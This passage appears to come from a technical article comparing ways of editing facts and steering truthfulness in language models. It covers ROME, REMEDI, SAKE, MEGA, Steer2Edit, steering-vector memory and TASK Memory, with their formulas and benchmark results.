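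The advantages are reversed for a misconception, such as a model's claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. ITI doesn't require a list of myths. It adds its usual vectors, which may make "nothing in particular happens" more likely than "arthritis" and may also correct a myth about broken mirrors, though the result is unreliable.

ROME requires a fact to be written as a subject, relation and object, and the misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis doesn't fit that form well. The subject could be "cracking your knuckles" and the relation "causes", but there is no correct object to replace "arthritis" because the true answer is that there is no effect. A question about "popping your finger joints" might also produce a different key, in which case the edit would have little effect. Each additional myth would need its own edit.

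### Steering that inserts a single fact

A steering vector can carry a specific fact if someone builds it for that fact and applies it in the right place. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called REMEDI, shortly before ITI. To make GPT-J treat Leonhard Euler as someone who works in opera, they run a sentence stating this through the model and average the activations over the words that express the new fact. This gives a vector $h_{attr}$. They then replace the activation at the last token of Euler's name with

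$$z = h_{entity} + W h_{attr} + b$$

Hernandez and colleagues trained *W* and *b*, which are not part of the model, on 5,000 CounterFact records to make the new answer likely and the old one unlikely, with little change to the predictions in between. After that, a new fact needs no further training.

REMEDI acts on one token in one layer. In terms of ROME's formula, the user manually sets the gate to 1 at the chosen name and 0 everywhere else. The next table gives the results on 5,000 other CounterFact records. "Identity" measures how similar the model's descriptions of the subject are before and after the change.

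| Method | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 28.6 |

REMEDI's neighbourhood score is perfect by design, because Euler's vector is never applied to another mathematician. A perfect score would be less certain if a system had to determine automatically when to apply the vector. REMEDI was also the worst of the four at preserving the subject's identity. After the change, GPT-J described Euler as a composer born in Venice.

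The same approach can reinforce information already in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and asked for the person's occupation. The right answer ranked first 55% of the time without REMEDI, and 71% of the time after REMEDI added the sentence's content to the person's name.

Later methods replace the hand-set gate with a scope detector, a separate component that decides whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. *SAKE* (2025) steers only when the detector finds a match. It transforms the activations with a matrix and a bias, chosen so that activations for the old fact take on the average and spread of those for the new one. On questions that combine the new fact with another, this transformation scored 44.3% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 20.8% for adding a constant vector. On GPT-2 XL the difference was only about two points.

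Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked for the best place to steer by examining models that had already been edited. Most earlier work had traced facts before editing them, which Hase and colleagues found to be a poor guide to where to edit. Cao and colleagues split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each attention and MLP layer, then measured how editing changed them. They compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and putting the fact in the prompt. When an edit worked, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one.

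This fits the account in which late attention heads extract a property from the subject's vector. An edit to the weights of an early MLP layer may therefore take effect largely through attention layers it did not change. However, the measurements are observational, so they do not show that each layer's contribution was necessary.

Cao and colleagues then built MEGA, which steers attention outputs and the residual stream across a range of middle and late layers. It uses SAKE's detector and leaves the weights unchanged. They tested it on 120 CounterFact edits and 120 edits of popular subjects from RippleEdits. "Challenged" refers to two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact. Of the two combination tests, the first uses a further fact about the new object and the second uses one about another subject.

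| Model and method | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Challenged | Popular subjects, edited answer | Popular subjects, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL** | | | | | |
| ROME | 80 | 86 | 36 and 7 | 96 | 22 and 0 |
| SAKE | 85 | 83 | 99 and 99 | 45 | 60 and 35 |
| MEGA | 93 | 87 | 100 and 100 | 80 | 28 and 45 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | | | |
| ROME | 81 | 91 | 3 and 41 | 99 | 20 and 4 |
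| SAKE | 83 | 84 | 92 and 96 | 47 | 13 and 24 |
| MEGA | 91 | 89 | 100 and 97 | 82 | 7 and 25 |

Steering did far better than ROME when the prompt challenged the fact, probably because it acts late in the model, after the challenge has had its effect. Steering still handled the consequences of an edited fact poorly. On Llama 2, MEGA correctly answered only 7% of one kind of combined question and 25% of the other, and ROME had the higher average score on popular subjects.

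The comparison has some weaknesses. Cao and colleagues report MEGA's results with the best range of layers for each dataset and model. SAKE's 13% on Llama 2 is far below the 44.3% reported in its own paper, although both figures come from the same collection of popular subjects. Cao and colleagues used a smaller, rebalanced subset and generated new paraphrases, which may explain the gap. They tested single edits in two old models.

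### Turning a truth vector into weight edits

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a steering vector for a general behaviour, such as truthfulness, and turns it into many small weight changes. The aim is to alter only the parts of the model that affect the behaviour, instead of adding the same vector everywhere.

The vector *v* is the difference between the average outputs for truthful and untruthful answers, which the researchers calculate separately for the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. They then treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a component with its own matrix *W*, and give it a rank-one update:

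$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat{v}\,\hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\|W^{\top}v\|}$$

As in ROME, one vector sets the direction of the change and another determines which inputs trigger it. For an input *h*, the trigger $\hat{k}^{\top}h$ is proportional to $v^{\top}Wh$, which measures how far the component's output already points along *v*. The update therefore strengthens or weakens the component's existing contribution to truthfulness.

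A positive *λ* can therefore also do harm, because the method relies on the component's average behaviour. If a component usually writes in the truthful direction but writes against it for some input, the update pushes that output further in the wrong direction.

To set *λ*, Sun and colleagues calculate a score *g*, the cosine similarity between *v* and the component's average output. With *ρ* for the overall limit on editing and *α* for how strongly the method favours changing few components,

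$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

If *ρ* is 0.4 and *α* is 0.5, a component with a score of 0.5 gets a *λ* of 1.5, and one with a score of −0.3 gets −0.5. A component with a score of 0.1 stays unchanged. For truthfulness, most of the useful changes were in a few attention heads, and in several models the changes mainly weakened heads that pointed away from the truth. ITI also acts on attention heads, but Wang and Veitch's results are a reason not to conclude that truth is stored there.

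Sun and colleagues measured truthfulness as how often a model gave a true TruthfulQA answer a higher probability than a plausible false one, and utility as average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, truthfulness rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, while utility fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. On Expert-FACTOR, another test of false statements, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 54.2%. Averaged over the two models tested, truthfulness was 9.8% better than with the strongest steering baseline at the same utility.

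The exact balance between truthfulness and utility depends on which model labels the answers. QwQ-32B, a language model, had labelled the original answers truthful or untruthful. When Claude Opus 4.6 relabelled them, its labels matched QwQ-32B's on 84%. With the new labels, truthfulness rose less, to 50.6%, but utility was 66.3%, slightly above the unedited model's.

One experiment tests whether dependence on the input matters by replacing $\hat{k}$ with the component's average input, which makes the trigger respond similarly to almost everything. On Llama 3, truthfulness stayed at 50.4% but utility collapsed to 25.3%, so a selective trigger can prevent serious damage. On Gemma 2 2B, the same replacement barely changed either score.

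Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to general truthfulness by giving it activations from groups of examples instead of individual facts. The adapted version had no meaningful effect, scoring 39.9% on TruthfulQA. They attribute such failures to AlphaEdit changing only one MLP layer, whereas the behaviour they want to alter spans many layers and involves attention. The published comparison of *Steer2Edit* with ITI covers only refusal of harmful requests, so it doesn't establish that *Steer2Edit* makes models more truthful than ITI does.

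### Facts stored as steering vectors

REMEDI, SAKE and MEGA train or fit their interventions to produce a particular answer. A simpler method records how a statement changes a model's activations and adds the same change back later. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested this with facts and preferences that a user mentions in one conversation and an assistant needs in another.

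If a user says "My dog's name is Pepper," Jumle runs an ordinary follow-up message through the model with and without that sentence before it, then averages the difference in activations over the words of the follow-up. It stores the resulting vector with a key for the conversation's topic, using the same least-squares update as ROME and MEMIT. In a later conversation, it adds the stored vector in three late layers if the topic matches the key closely enough.

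The matching worked well. At one strength setting, about 98% of the two Qwen3.5 models' replies to unrelated prompts were token-for-token identical to their replies without the memory. When Jumle forced the gate open, that share fell to 6% in one model and 10% in the other. The failures therefore came from what the vectors contained.

To test whether a model could use a fact, Jumle gave it requests that needed the fact without asking for it, such as a birthday message to the user's sister. With the fact in the prompt, 96% and 98% of the two models' replies were coherent and used the fact correctly. With a stored vector, at most 15% and 12% were. Stronger steering made the models mention the fact more often, but mostly in loops. When asked for the dog's name, one model began with "I" and then repeated "Pepper" over and over. The stored facts did not help with yes-or-no questions either.

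Jumle's explanation is that a stored vector is a fixed average of something the model normally recomputes. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can use attention to retrieve from "Pepper" the information the current question requires. The stored vector contains only what the fact's effects had in common across the words of the follow-up, and the same vector is added at every position. For a fact about a name, it does little more than make the model more likely to output that name.

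Two results support this account. When Jumle converted the stored vectors into words, the right name ranked near the top only in about the last sixth of the network, where the model predicts the next word. In a separate experiment on seven facts, Jumle copied activations from a prompt about a dog called Pepper into one about a dog called Rocky. Copying the activation at the name was enough to change the answer to Pepper, while copying the one at "dog" in the question had no effect, so the model was retrieving the name from the position where the user had given it.

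Preferences survived better, because "I'm vegetarian" affects many questions about food in a similar way. But they worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and one of Jumle's planned tests of this claim failed. Some stored dislikes turned into likes, depending on which text Jumle subtracted. Suppose one coordinate represents jazz and another the user's attitude. "I can't stand jazz" might be (3, −1) and "I'm a huge jazz fan" (3, 1). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (0, −2), a pure dislike. The average of similar complaints about rock and classical music might be (0, −1), and subtracting that instead leaves (3, 0), which represents jazz without the dislike. With a memory made the second way, the 9-billion-parameter model recommended Miles Davis and Bill Evans to a user who had said they couldn't stand jazz.

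Activations may still be able to carry a fact despite these results. REMEDI optimises its vector to produce the right answer and adds it at the subject's name in an early layer, where later attention heads can use it. ROME does much the same by changing the weights. Jumle's method instead used unoptimised differences as its vectors and added them in late layers at every position. The experiment also covered only 12 facts and two models from one family.

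### Choosing a vector for each question

*TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fact in text and uses steering only to control whether the model follows that text. A model with a correct note in its prompt can still repeat the outdated fact from its weights or apply the note to the wrong subject. Across five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, the first error occurred in up to 46% of answers where the weights held the old fact. The second occurred in up to 24% of answers about similar subjects that the model had known without the note.

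A single vector that makes the model rely on its notes would reduce the first error but worsen the second, so Zhao and colleagues train two vectors for each note. The vector $v^+$ makes the model follow the note, and $v^-$ makes it answer as if the note were absent.

The system uses ROME's gate, $g(k)$, to decide whether to add $v^+$ or $v^-$. It calculates $g(k)$ at every token of the question and adds $v^+$ if the largest value reaches a threshold, and $v^-$ otherwise. The threshold is midway between the lowest value for prompts about the note's own subject and the highest value for similar prompts about other subjects. In the two-dimensional example, a threshold of 0.9 would separate the edited subject from both neighbours, whose gates were 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold removes the partial leakage that an ordinary ROME edit allows.

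The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 300 CounterFact edits. Except in the rows marked otherwise, the prompt included the note for every question, including those about other subjects.

| What the model received | New answer on paraphrases | Correct answers about neighbours preserved | New answer wrongly given for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note only | 88.2 | 67.8 | 39.2 |
| Note and one ungated vector | 88.2 | 60.9 | 43.5 |
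| Note and ROME-style edit | 96.8 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Note and gated pair of vectors | 96.7 | 81.7 | 7.5 |
| Vectors without the note | 1.7 | 83.9 | 1.5 |
| ROME-style edit without the note | 79.7 | 94.8 | 2.8 |

The fifth row agrees with Jumle's finding, since the vectors supply almost no facts without the note. The vectors also have little to do with the particular fact. Replacing every pair with the average over all 300 notes, while keeping each note's own gate, lowered the overall score only from 0.919 to 0.909, so deciding when to apply each vector matters most.

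In a more realistic test, the system held all 300 notes and had to find the right one. Standard text search gave an overall score of 0.782. Hiding notes whose gate stayed closed raised it to 0.898, and adding the vectors raised it to 0.950. About two thirds of the improvement came from using ROME's gate as a filter, without steering.

Weight editing still helped with multi-step questions. On MQuAKE, Qwen3-8B answered 69.0% of them correctly with the notes alone, 5.5% with the edits alone and 76.8% with both. Zhao and colleagues load each edit only when needed and can then remove it exactly. Adding the pair of vectors to the notes lowered the score to 62.2%. When a question doesn't name the subject of its second step, the gate stays closed and $v^-$ suppresses a note that the model needs. The researchers therefore use only $v^+$ for multi-step questions.

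The system makes the model follow its notes whether or not they are true, so someone still has to check the notes. Its advantage was also much smaller when the information wasn't structured as simple triples. On 1,230 questions about long conversations, adding the vectors raised accuracy from 32.8% to 34.2%.
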